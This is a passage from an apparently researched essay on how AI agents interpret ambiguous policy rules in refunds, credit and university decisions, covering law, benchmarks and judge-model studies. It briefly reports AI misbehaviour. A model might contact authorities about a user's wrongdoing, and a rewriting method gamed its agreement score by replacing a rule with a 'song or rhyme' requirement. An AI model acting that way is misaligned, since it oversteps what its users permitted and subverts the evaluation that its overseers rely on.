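Extraverted and anxious customers did slightly better than others, relative to the company's interests, and agreeable customers did slightly worse. The strongest correlation, for anxiety, was 0.109, which accounts for about 1% of the variation. The statistical tests seem to treat all 1,600 conversations as independent, although they involved only ten customer personas, so one or two unusual ones could have produced the pattern. The direction is still plausible, because an agent that gives way to persistent customers would disadvantage polite ones who accept the first answer. A shop would not notice this unless it compared the outcomes of similar requests.

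The agent's assigned manner had a clearer effect. The researchers wrote five versions, from "direct" to "very helpful". With each of the four models, direct agents refused most often and very helpful agents least often. The association between manner and refusals was modest, at 0.19 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The instructions behind these labels affected how the agent interpreted the rules as well as its tone. The direct agent was told to decide strictly by the policy, whereas the very helpful one could bend small rules and approve borderline cases. A shop that used one in its app and the other on its website would in effect have two return policies, and customers could not discover this by reading the published one. The marketing department might even have chosen how the policy was interpreted while believing it was choosing a brand voice.

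### Moffatt v. Air Canada

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claim decided by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, tested who is responsible for a chatbot's account of a policy. Jake Moffatt, a passenger whose grandmother died in November 2022, asked the airline's chatbot about reduced bereavement fares. It replied that customers who had "already travelled" could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But the reply linked to a page on the airline's website that said the policy did not cover requests made after travel.

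Moffatt bought full-price tickets from Vancouver to Toronto and back, applied for the discount within a week, and spent months writing to Air Canada. In February 2023 an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot. Individuals won their Robodebt appeals while the system stayed the same, whereas Air Canada promised to fix the chatbot for everyone a year before Moffatt received any money. The fix would help later customers avoid Moffatt's mistake by giving them the stricter answer.

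Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the chatbot was "just a part of Air Canada's website". Air Canada also pointed to the correct page, but could not explain why customers should trust that page over the chatbot or check one against the other. It also relied on its contract terms but did not supply a copy. The tribunal ordered the airline to pay C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

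The airline had to compensate Moffatt, but the chatbot's answer did not become airline policy. Moffatt's claim was for negligent misrepresentation, which requires that a person reasonably relied on a careless statement that was untrue, inaccurate or misleading, and lost money. A customer who acted on a favorable answer can make this claim. A customer whose request an agent wrongly refuses usually hasn't relied on the refusal, and would have to argue from the contract or consumer law instead.

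Moffatt could also show that the chatbot contradicted a written rule. If one agent tells a customer that shoes worn indoors count as unused and another refuses to take them back, the customer would find it harder to call the first answer inaccurate, because it was a defensible reading of the policy. The customer could still say that it was misleading. A screenshot would help in either case, and Moffatt had one that showed the tribunal the chatbot's exact words.

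As a small-claims ruling, the *Moffatt* decision carries limited weight. Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, a note to other lawyers, called it "a low-level decision" with a rather superficial analysis. Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, saw it as an incremental step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools. But the decision remains a standard reference for businesses, and more than two years later PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) still traced companies' legal exposure for chatbot errors to it. It also contrasts with the Australian tax case, in which a court let the tax office go back on an automated letter because nobody had made a decision.

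### Reaching a person, and what that person can do

The obvious safeguard against an inconsistent agent is an employee who can review the case. In the benchmark, agents escalated about one conversation in six, and escalation was among the outcomes that best fitted the policy. But those conversations ended at escalation, so the experiment does not show what a human would have decided.

From 1 January 2027, a California law will require businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue to make human employees easier for customers to reach. According to the enacted text in GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026), a business must make a good-faith effort to connect a customer who asks for a human within 15 minutes or provide an appointment within one business day. Penalties run up to $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for each later one. Only public prosecutors can enforce the law, so customers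 cannot sue under it.

Salesforce, Zendesk and Genesys are already building the handoff to a human into their AI service products, according to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026). Zendesk no longer charges for conversations that a human finishes, which removes one cost of escalation for shops that use its software.

The law guarantees customers a conversation with an employee, but it does not require the employee to have the power to reverse the agent's decision, to see how the agent interpreted the policy, or to give reasons. A shop could comply by connecting the shoe buyer to someone who only reads the refusal aloud. According to CalMatters' *AB 1609* (2026), an earlier version of the bill would have required a complaints process, but only for customers who could not reach a human. Legislators dropped that requirement.

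British guidance focuses more on the decisions themselves. The Competition and Markets Authority's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) tells businesses that they are as responsible for an AI agent as for an employee, even if another company supplied it. Breaking consumer law can cost a business up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. When an agent handles refunds, the authority wants someone with appropriate experience to review its conversations regularly. If the agent sometimes overlooks a shop's extended returns period, for instance, the shop should quickly refine the agent's prompts.

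Such a review could correct how the agent interprets a rule for all later customers, without waiting for one of them to complain. It works best where the right answer is clear, as with a returns period that the shop has already promised. If a reviewer finds that the agent has accepted some lightly tested headphones and refused others, someone must decide what "unused" means, and the guidance does not say who should decide or whether to tell customers. Its refund example ends with improving the prompts and does not mention the customers whom the agent has already refused.

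Neither the California law nor the British guidance requires companies to publish how often their agents refuse refunds or how often staff reverse those refusals. Medicare Advantage insurers must now report comparable figures, which at least show when a large share of contested decisions is overturned on review.

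## Dun & Bradstreet Austria: how far European rights to an explanation reach

A business can comply with California's customer-service law by connecting a customer to an employee who gives no reasons. But for some automated decisions, the EU's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved". In February 2025, the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), ruled on what that phrase requires in a case about a phone contract costing €10 a month.

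### The refused phone contract

The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) concerns a customer, CK, whom an Austrian mobile operator turned down after an automated check rated her credit standing as too low. Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which sells credit assessments, had run the check. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the company to explain the logic behind the check. The company went to court, arguing that it did not have to tell her anything more because of a trade secret.

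Dun & Bradstreet Austria had sent CK only a score and a statement that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". This information suggested that her credit standing was very good, so she couldn't tell whether the company had used the wrong data, calculated a second score differently, or applied a stricter standard of creditworthiness.

In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court held that the company had broken the GDPR. The company sent nothing further, but the City Council of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the company had already done enough. CK challenged that decision before Vienna's Administrative Court, which asked an expert what a sufficient explanation would contain. The expert listed CK's data, the formula, the value the company had given her on each factor, and the ranges of data that received the same value. To let CK check this,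 the expert also wanted a list of the scores the company had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

### What the company has to explain

The Vienna court asked the CJEU whether the GDPR required that much. The CJEU held that CK was entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, in a form she could understand. Neither a complicated formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, and the company could not use the complexity of its system as an excuse. The Vienna court might, however, accept a statement of how far different data would have changed the result.

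A layperson can follow that kind of explanation more easily than the expert's list, but will find it harder to verify. The judges did address the contradiction in CK's case, saying that the company would have to explain the difference if the Vienna court confirmed that her real profile differed from the one she had received.

The judges had to interpret an unclear rule. "Meaningful" corresponds to "useful" in the Dutch and Portuguese versions of the GDPR and to "relevant" in the Romanian, while the English and German words can refer either to the information's value or to how easy it is to understand. The court treated these meanings as complementary and published its reasoning. According to the CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the ruling also binds other national courts that face a similar issue. CK's complaint thus led to an interpretation that applies across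 the EU, more than five years after she had won in Austria. The CJEU does not decide the underlying case, so her own dispute went back to Vienna.

Austrian law generally denied people access to their data if it would reveal a trade secret. The CJEU held that the GDPR rules out such a blanket exclusion. A company that claims a trade secret must show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. A company that wanted to keep an AI agent's prompt secret could have to go through the same process with a regulator.

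### Which decisions count as solely automated

The right to an explanation supports the rights in Article 22 of the GDPR. That article generally bars decisions based "solely on automated processing" if they have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract with the person, authorized by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. When a law authorizes the decision, that law must include suitable safeguards, but Article 22 doesn't list them. Someone disputing an automated benefits decision may therefore have to look for these rights in the benefits legislation.

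Companies could try to avoid Article 22 by dividing up the work, with the credit agency saying it only supplied a number and the operator saying its own staff made the decision. The CJEU closed most of this loophole in a 2023 ruling on SCHUFA, a German credit agency. Producing the score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract, as the law firm Arthur Cox explains in *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*.

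Article 22 can still apply to a decision that a human has signed. Guidelines that European data protection authorities revised in 2018 require meaningful oversight by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. Justin Fox would have struggled to meet that standard, because he could not identify any humanities grant he had kept after disagreeing with ChatGPT.

The requirement of a significant effect probably excludes many retail disputes. The GDPR's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of such an effect, and a refused refund for one pair of shoes is much less serious.

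### Whether the explanation would reveal a reading

CK's case involved a prediction about her future behavior, not the meaning of a written rule. Suppose instead that the operator's policy requires a "stable income", and its AI agent rejects a freelancer who earned €2,300 in each of eleven months and €800 in the twelfth. The operator explains that it used the freelancer's monthly earnings and would have approved the contract if the freelancer had earned €1,100 in the worst month. A national court might accept this kind of what-if statement, but it fits at least two readings of the policy.

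| Reading of "stable income" | Applicant, with €800 in the worst month | Applicant, with €1,100 in that month | Someone earning €600 every month |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least €1,100 in every month | Refused | Approved | Refused |
| No month below half the monthly average | Refused | Approved | Approved |

If the operator uses the second reading, the applicant has a good objection, because the operator would accept someone who earns less every month than the applicant earned in their worst month. But the applicant can't tell from the explanation whether that objection applies.

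A lawyer for the applicant would first argue from the purpose of the right, since the CJEU reasoned that people cannot properly contest a decision unless they understand the reasons for it. If the dispute is about what "stable" means, an applicant who isn't told the meaning can contest only the earnings figures. The lawyer would add that the definition of "stable" is naturally one of the "principles actually applied", and that the judges cited guidelines under which companies should explain the rationale for a decision or the criteria behind it.

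The operator's lawyer would reply that the right belongs to data protection law and concerns the use of personal data. According to the judgment, the explanation must let people understand which of their data the company used. The press release adds "and how they have been used", but it is not binding. The operator has identified the data and supplied a what-if statement, and the court did not require companies to describe every step. The judgment does not mention interpretations of a company's policy or the alternatives the company rejected.

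The applicant has the better argument where a system applies a written rule, because the CJEU derived the content of the right from what people need to contest a decision. But the CJEU left national courts room to accept less, and a court thinking only of cases like CK's could easily approve the statement about the worst month.

More what-if statements could indirectly reveal which reading the agent used. If the applicant had earned only €1,500 in each of the eleven better months, the first reading would still lead to a refusal, but the second would lead to an approval, since €800 is more than half of the new average of about €1,442. But the applicant would need to be able to choose which figures to vary, and the ruling doesn't provide for that. An agent built on a language model might also answer differently from one run to the next, as the retail agents did, so a changed outcome might reflect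 chance rather than the changed figures.

### The AI Act's right, and when it begins

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act can apply even when a person makes the final decision. It covers decisions based on the output of "high-risk" AI systems listed in the Act's Annex III, including those for recruitment, school admissions and access to public benefits, but excludes safety components of critical infrastructure. The decision must have a legal or similarly significant effect that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights (Osborne Clarke, 2026, text of the Act with this year's amendments marked).

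The organization that used the system must then explain the AI's role and "the main elements of the decision taken". This wording may help someone dispute an interpretation more than a duty to identify data would, since the meaning given to a rule is arguably a main element of any decision under it. But Article 86 gives no right to have the decision changed, and it applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right to an explanation. Annex III does not list ordinary refund decisions.

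The date from which Article 86 applies is open to interpretation. The Act has applied in general since 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III until 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems. Article 86 is in a different chapter, so on its face it already applies. But the postponed sections include the rules for classifying systems as high-risk, as *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, points out. The postponement covers credit assessment, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). A bank could therefore argue that no credit-scoring system is legally high-risk yet and that nobody can use Article 86 against it. A rejected borrower could answer that the system is already "listed in Annex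 III", as Article 86 requires.

Older systems may stay outside the right for much longer. When a high-risk system is on the market before Chapter III starts to apply, the amended Act covers its operators only if the design later changes significantly. Read literally, this means a lender that keeps an old scoring model unchanged might never owe anyone an Article 86 explanation. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

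The same regulation states that the AI Act does not affect the GDPR, so Article 22 is unchanged. A companion proposal that would amend the GDPR is still under negotiation. In the European Commission's version, a company could use the contract exception even if a human could have made the decision. EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups, objected that this would move Article 22 away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* later reported that a compromise draft among member states had dropped the change.

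According to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026), member states settled their negotiating position on 21 October 2026. They must still agree on a text with the European Parliament, so Article 22 remains in force as it stands. Proposed changes to Article 12 could matter just as much to someone like CK. The campaign group Liberties warns that these changes would make it harder for people to get access to the data companies hold on them, and the right to an explanation is part of that right of access.

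### Whether human reviewers change anything

The right to human intervention does little to protect people if the reviewer simply confirms the software's decision. Polish job centers began using software in 2014 to sort unemployed people into three categories that determined what help they could receive. Staff could change the category but did so in fewer than one case in a hundred, according to *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland*, a 2015 report by Niklas, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Szymielewicz. The figure suggests that staff rarely reconsidered the result, though it doesn't show how many people were put in the wrong category.

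Staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, use a risk score to help decide which reports of possible child abuse or neglect to investigate. For a time, the software miscalculated some scores, which allowed a better test. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova found in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) that staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. Staff could compare the score with the caller's account and other records.

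People may also defer to advice whether or not it comes from a computer. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) ran three experiments in the Netherlands, one with civil servants, and found no evidence that participants followed an algorithm's advice more readily than the same advice from a human expert.

All three studies concern predictions or classifications of people, so they offer only indirect evidence about disputed interpretations of rules. The Pennsylvania result suggests that reviewers catch mistakes when they can check the output against something independent. If a reviewer of the freelancer's case saw only the payslips and the words "income not stable", they would find the payslips accurate and probably confirm the refusal. To reconsider the interpretation, the reviewer would need to know what the agent took "stable" to mean and what the applicant thinks it should mean.

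### California's stricter test for human involvement

California's privacy regulator has written a similar standard for reviewers into binding rules. From 1 January 2027, businesses covered by the state's privacy law must follow the rules when they use automated technology to replace, or substantially replace, human judgment in significant decisions. The rules don't apply if a human involved in the decision knows how to interpret the output, analyzes it along with other relevant information, and has authority to change the decision.

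If nobody meets that test, the business must notify people beforehand, explain the decision on request and, with exceptions, let them opt out of the automated process. One exception covers businesses that let people appeal to a qualified human reviewer who can overturn the decision.

The rules cover lending, housing, education, employment and healthcare. A phone contract like CK's might fall outside them, and a shop's refund almost certainly does. The rules also don't apply to government agencies. The explanation must show how the technology processed the person's information to produce its output and how the business used that output. This leaves much the same doubt as in Europe about whether the explanation must include the meaning given to a rule. But a Californian business may leave trade secrets out of the explanation without first submitting them to a regulator or court.

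## Measuring where a rule supports more than one reading

An organization cannot explain how its AI agent interpreted a rule unless it notices that the rule supports more than one reading. One way to find such rules is to have several interpreters apply the same text to the same cases and measure how often they disagree. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) did this with 56 rules adapted from principles that Anthropic published in 2023 for training its model Claude. Five language models judged whether chatbot responses complied with the rules. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations tested.

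### Five judges and 56 rules

The conversations came from WildChat, a collection of real exchanges between users and ChatGPT. Each judge saw one rule, the user's prompt and the response, and answered yes or no. The most disputed rule requires a response to "clearly recognize a right to universal equality", along with fair treatment and protection against discrimination. The judges disagreed about it in 94% of conversations. They disagreed in 86% when the rule was that a response must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit".

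Few everyday conversations have anything to do with either subject. Suppose a user asks for a pasta recipe and gets one. The recipe neither denies anyone's equality nor recognizes a right to it. A judge who treats silence as compliance will answer yes, and one who wants an explicit statement will answer no. The adaptation may have caused some of this disagreement, because under Anthropic's principles a model chose the better of two responses, whereas the adapted rules state what every response "must" do. Someone comparing two responses never has to decide how much support for equality is enough. The 94% therefore doesn't measure how often models disagree about Anthropic's own text.

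He et al. measure disagreement with Shannon entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the share of judges giving each answer. With two possible answers, entropy runs from 0 bits when all judges agree to 1 bit when they split evenly.

| Split among five judges | Calculation | Entropy in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | No disagreement | 0 |
| 4–1 | 0.8 × 0.32 + 0.2 × 2.32 | 0.72 |
| 3–2 | 0.6 × 0.74 + 0.4 × 1.32 | 0.97 |

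The equality rule's entropy averaged 0.81. Five judges tossing coins would split in 94% of conversations and average 0.83, so the panel was about as divided on this rule as chance would make it. The judges may not have been guessing, though, because entropy would be even higher if three of them always accepted silence and two never did. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, a 2026 study of models rating chatbot responses, found substantial disagreement between judges that were each fairly consistent with themselves, which suggests stable differences. Entropy alone doesn't show whether a decision came from a stable reading, which a person disputing it could argue against, or from chance, which they couldn't.

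The five judges date from 2024 and 2025. Several of the same researchers later tested newer models on a different question. In *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) examined whether a model interprets a rule the same way when given that rule alone as when given a long list of rules. They gave six judges, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, 57 rules simplified from OpenAI's published specification for its models. Depending on the judge, verdicts on 65% to 79% of the rules changed significantly, and they were nearly always more lenient with the full list. In one conversation, a user asked whether melatonin was safe for a 10-year-old, and the response suggested trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 found a violation when given only the rule on regulated advice, but none when given the whole list.

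Liao and colleagues also found that a judge's verdict on the whole list contradicted its separate verdicts more often as the list grew, from roughly 10–30% of scenarios with two rules to 40–80% with 57. Some of that increase is expected because a longer list gives a judge more chances to contradict itself. If a judge had an independent 2% chance, for each rule, of flagging it alone but not as part of the list, contradictions would appear in 4% of scenarios with two rules and 68% with 57. The shift on individual rules is better evidence, so a shop that tests how its agent interprets "unused" in isolation may get a different interpretation once the agent has the full returns policy in its prompt. The second interpretation isn't necessarily wrong, since lawyers also read a provision in light of those around it, but a court would explain how the other provisions affected its reading.

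### Telling the judge how to interpret

The first remedy from He and colleagues is to add an instruction on how to interpret rules to the judge's prompt. They wrote twelve such instructions, modeled on theories and canons that courts use. "Narrow" tells the judge to apply the ordinary meaning of the words without guessing at their purpose. "Broad" tells it to serve the purpose, even against the literal text. "Omitted Case" tells it not to stretch a rule to situations the rule doesn't address. They tried all twelve on the five rules the judges had disagreed on most.

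| What the response must do | Entropy with no instruction | With the best instruction | With the worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognize a right to equality | 0.81 | 0.55 | 0.79 |
| Show a desire solely for humanity's benefit | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.71 |
| Show flexibility and prefer human control | 0.64 | 0.43 | 0.67 |
| Minimize assumptions about the user | 0.59 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Show caution and conservative judgment | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.57 |

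The best instruction cut entropy by a quarter to a third, but much disagreement remained, and no single instruction was best for every rule. Some instructions also introduced disagreement in cases where the judges had agreed. For the rule about humanity's benefit, all twelve instructions lowered average entropy, but with eleven of them, the typical increase in cases where the judges had agreed was larger than the typical reduction in disputed cases.

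Even if an instruction made the judges agree perfectly, they might agree on the wrong reading. For the running shoes that a customer tried on in the living room, all five judges might answer "used" under "Narrow", because someone has worn them, and "unused" under "Broad", because the shop can still sell them as new. Entropy is zero in both cases, but the customer gets a refund only under "Broad". Leaving out the instruction can also favor one reading, since He and colleagues found that the models leaned toward broad interpretations by default, though not for every rule.

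### Rewriting the rule

The second remedy changes the text of the rules. He and colleagues created twelve interpreters by giving one model, Qwen2.5-32B, each of the twelve instructions in turn. A smaller model then proposed new wordings for the five rules on which these interpreters disagreed most. In the simpler version, a program kept whichever of ten candidates produced the least disagreement and repeated the process. The other version used reinforcement learning to reward the smaller model for agreement among the interpreters and for staying close to the original words.

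| Original rule | Entropy | Selected rewrite | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Discourage and oppose" torture, slavery and cruelty | 0.27 | "Not promote or condone" them | 0.03 |
| "Respect" everyone's privacy, reputation and property rights | 0.35 | "Not infringe upon" them | 0.10 |
| "Minimize" long-term risks for humanity | 0.34 | "Prioritize actions that reduce" those risks | 0.02 |

The first rewrite turns a duty into a prohibition. A history of the slave trade that condemned nothing might violate the original rule but comply with the new one. He and colleagues acknowledge that this rule's meaning shifted, although their discussion mixes up which wording is old and which is new. Seven people compared the texts for them, and a majority saw no substantial change in any of the selected rewrites. But those people compared the sentences without applying them to cases, where the difference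 would have been easier to see.

The near-zero scores are also less impressive than they look, because the researchers tested the rewrites on 5,000 randomly chosen conversations. Any interpreter can agree that a conversation about cooking does not promote torture. A better test would use only conversations that mention the rule's subject.

The simpler method pursued agreement alone, and it replaced the rule on long-term risks with a requirement that every response include an original "song or rhyme" promoting safety and positive behavior. Judges can easily agree on whether a response contains a song. For four of the five rules, most of the seven people did not think this method's rewrite preserved the meaning. He and colleagues conclude that a human should review any rewrite, and they accept that consistent judgments may not match what the rule's author intended.

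### DELTA: testing a policy on concrete cases

A newer measure, called DELTA, focuses on cases chosen to be difficult. In *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026) score a policy by how much people disagree about what it implies in each case. Each rater says whether the policy permits the case and whether it prohibits it. An answer of only "permits" counts as 1, only "prohibits" counts as 0, and both or neither counts as 0.5. If the average across raters is x, the case scores 4x(1 − x), and the policy's DELTA score is the average over all cases.

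The formula splits exactly into disagreement between raters and indecision within each rater. Suppose five people consider whether a return policy covers shoes worn indoors.

| Answers from five raters | Score | From disagreement between raters | From individual indecision |
|---|---|---|---|
| All say it permits the return | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Three say it permits, two say it prohibits | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0 |
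| Two permit, two prohibit, one neither | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| All say it does neither | 1 | 0 | 1 |

A drafter can use the split to distinguish a clause that people read in conflicting ways from one that leaves everyone unsure. The last row also shows a weakness in the measure, since a clear but narrow policy can score as highly ambiguous if the cases fall outside it. Dong and colleagues stress that scores are comparable only between policies tested on the same cases with the same raters.

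Recruiting people for every draft would be slow, so the researchers also built a simulated version. GPT-5 reads two policies at a time and, where possible, writes cases that comply with one and violate the other. It also creates raters in opposed pairs, such as a university administrator and a student activist. A second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, writes a paragraph about each rater's values and concerns, then answers the two questions as that person would.

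To check the simulation against people, the researchers wrote 20 university speech policies, ranging from a ban on inciting imminent lawless action to "The university affirms its commitment to truth." The cases were 20 real controversies, including one about a mathematics instructor who added the word "nonviolently" to a loyalty oath. Thirty Americans, split evenly among Republicans, Democrats and independents, rated each policy. The simulated and human rankings had a correlation of 0.48, where 1 would be a perfect match. This moderate correlation, found on a single topic, is enough to suggest which clauses deserve attention but not to replace asking the people a policy affects.

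Asking a model directly how ambiguous each policy was matched the human ranking much less closely. Dong and colleagues then built a harder test from policies that sound vague but lead the simulated raters to agree, and others that sound concrete but divide them. DELTA ranked all ten policies that produced agreement as the least ambiguous, while the direct ratings nearly reversed that order. The researchers designed the test to expose the weaknesses of direct ratings, so it doesn't show how DELTA would handle examples designed to fool it. It does show that a company shouldn't rely on asking a model whether its policy is clear.

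### Why unanimous models can share a contestable reading

The five models He and colleagues tested disagreed more on the equality rule than on any other. But when Qwen2.5-32B alone applied that rule under the twelve instructions, entropy peaked at 0.029, the lowest maximum they list for any rule. A company that tested its policy on a single model, even with many different prompts, could therefore approve a rule that other models would interpret differently. The rewritten rules' low scores also came from Qwen2.5-32B alone, so they don't establish that different models would agree on those rules.

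Clifford and colleagues (2026), cited by Dong and colleagues, found that different interpreters of the same AI constitution agreed only 73% of the time. They concluded that principles cannot be evaluated separately from whoever interprets them.

Adding models to a panel helps less than one would expect, because models tend to make the same mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had already answered each question. The number of independent votes in a panel of k judges is roughly k / (1 + (k − 1)r), where r is the average correlation between their errors. Here r was 0.391, so the nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more similarly correlated models could not raise that figure above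 about 2.6. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), a panel of ten judges counted as about 3.5 independent votes.

All nine of Kohli's models gave the same answer for 319 pairs, and on 29 of those they disagreed with the majority of the hundred people. Policies differ from sentence pairs, and a term like "unused" may have no correct reading. But models that make the same mistakes about what a sentence implies could plausibly also read a rule the same way. The five judges used by He and colleagues came from only three model families. If all five counted shoes worn indoors as used, entropy would be zero, but the customer could still reasonably dispute that reading.

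### Whether disagreement is a fault

He and colleagues treat disagreement mainly as something to reduce. They recognize that legislators sometimes leave wording open for good reasons, such as adapting to change, but argue that courts, agencies and precedent limit the resulting discretion. Models have no comparable constraints, so an open-ended rule is riskier when a model applies it. *Statutory Construction & Interpretation for AI*, a summary of the research written by Nadeem, He and colleagues, offers a possible example. Anthropic reported that a Claude Opus model might try to contact the authorities about a user's egregious wrongdoing. The published principles included one favoring responses that are "less risky for humanity in the long run", and reporting a user could be a way to follow it. Nobody has shown that this principle caused the behavior.

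Gur-Arieh and colleagues respond directly to the 56-rule experiment. They argue that the disputes over "humanity's benefit" reveal a moral choice on which reasonable people differ, and which a developer has handed to a model. Rewriting the rule until the judges agree would hide that choice without removing it.

Their argument is stronger as an objection to the remedy than as an explanation of the data. When judges disagree on 86% of ordinary conversations, many may differ only on whether a recipe has to mention benefits to humanity, and they are probably not divided over what those benefits are in each conversation. A drafter could settle whether the mention is required without suppressing anyone's values. The song-or-rhyme rule, by contrast, is an extreme case of what Gur-Arieh and colleagues fear, because a program ended the disagreement by eliminating the question in dispute.

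Dong and colleagues tested whether ambiguity helps people with different views support the same text. In four online public consultations, statements with higher DELTA scores did not get broader support across opposing groups. In a separate British experiment, more ambiguous statements drew fewer "strongly agree" responses without winning over many opponents. These are correlations among statements put to the public, and they provide little evidence about diplomats who knowingly leave a clause open.

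When a customer's refund depends on which model answers or on which run, as in the retail experiment, preserving disagreement inside the agent does little for the customer. The customer needs the shop to choose one meaning, apply it to everyone, and make clear that it was a choice. The shop can use an entropy or DELTA score to find ambiguous rules, but making the score a target lets software choose whichever meaning is easiest to apply consistently.

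Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a content-moderation process in which a model judges each case under several paraphrases of the same policy. If the verdicts differ, the system sends the case to the people who write the policy. They can decide what the policy should mean, or leave its meaning open and judge such cases themselves. The process would miss a case in which every paraphrase led the model to the same contestable verdict.

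## How an agent could disclose its reading and let people reopen it

If an agent reaches the same debatable verdict on every paraphrase of a policy, the first person to notice another reading may be the person it refuses. Suppose a university uses an agent to handle requests for deadline extensions, and the university's policy allows seven extra days after the death of a "close relative". A student whose grandmother has died asks for an extension, and the agent refuses because it doesn't count a grandparent as a close relative. The student can't check that interpretation because the policy doesn't define the term.

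The university could instead build the agent so that students learn how it reads the policy and can dispute that reading. *Contestable AI by Design* (Alfrink, 2022) proposes that people affected by a system get explanations, a way to request human intervention, and tools for examining the system, which third parties can also use on their behalf. It also proposes that developers invite disagreement while they build the system and learn from appeals once it is running. In a 2023 follow-up, *Contestable Camera Cars*, Alfrink and colleagues showed 17 civil servants a video of an imagined system and interviewed them about the obstacles. The interviews show what officials expect, but nobody used the system to dispute a decision.

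### Finding the word that decides the case

The agent first has to work out which part of the policy caused the refusal. The student applied before the deadline and supplied a death certificate, so the refusal depends only on the words "close relative".

The university can find many such terms before any student applies. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (Cao, 2026) proposes four tests for each clause of a policy.

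| Test | What it asks | Applied to the extension policy |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Does the clause cover this situation? | Does it apply when a close friend dies? |
| Boundary | Does it settle borderline cases? | Is a grandparent or step-parent a close relative? |
| Composition | Is it clear how the clauses combine? | Can a student add this extension to one for illness? |
| Assumption | Does it rely on something unstated? | Who judges how close a relationship was? |

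Cao applied the tests to the policies of a simulated airline and a simulated shop, and found 17 ambiguities before looking at how any agent had behaved. Five of them affected seven of the airline's 50 test tasks. Three models succeeded in 37% of attempts at those seven tasks and 51% of attempts at the rest, although some attempts marked as failures followed defensible readings that the benchmark's answer key didn't accept.

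The shop's two ambiguities caused no failures because its software blocked the disputed actions. For example, the policy left unclear whether a customer could cancel an order after modifying it, but the software rejected any further change. That kept the agents consistent, but it also settled the question where customers couldn't see it. The university would do the same if its request form offered only "parent", "sibling", "child" and "partner".

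### Testing another reading and choosing who decides

To find out whether another reading would reverse the refusal, the university can write different definitions into the policy and rerun the same request. It should run each version several times, because the retail experiment showed that an agent's decision can change by chance. The results might look like this.

| Definition added to the policy | Extensions granted in five runs |
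|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| Parents, siblings, children and partners | 0 |
| Those people and grandparents | 5 |

The definition clearly decides the case. The single extension in the first row also shows that, without a definition, the student's result depends partly on luck. The entropy of the answers could flag this problem but not suggest which definitions to try. The agent could better find those in the policy's purpose, earlier decisions and the university's other documents, such as a staff bereavement policy that includes grandparents.

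Asking the model for its interpretation is less reliable. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe how Kevin Newsom, a US judge considering an insurance dispute, asked ChatGPT whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping". The model answered yes or no depending on the prompt, with a tidy explanation either way. Gur-Arieh and colleagues would prefer interfaces that present several readings side by side and show where they differ.

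If every plausible definition leads to a refusal, the agent can refuse. If the university has already ruled on the term, the agent can follow the ruling. Otherwise someone with authority over the policy should choose the definition. In this example, an officer in the student office chooses the narrower one to reserve extensions for the most serious losses, and the agent sends the refusal.

Human review costs money. *Contestable Black Boxes* (Aler Tubella, Theodorou and colleagues, 2020) suggests that an organization might check only contested decisions against its rules, because checking every decision could be slow and expensive. But if the university wants to tell students about alternative readings, it has to test them before anyone complains. It can limit the work by testing only refusals and by deciding what each undefined term means instead of reviewing each case. Suppose 60 refusals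 a year depend on six undefined terms. Reviewing each refusal for half an hour would take 30 hours. Spending two hours on each term would take 12 hours, and students with the same problem would get the same answer.

### The record and the notice

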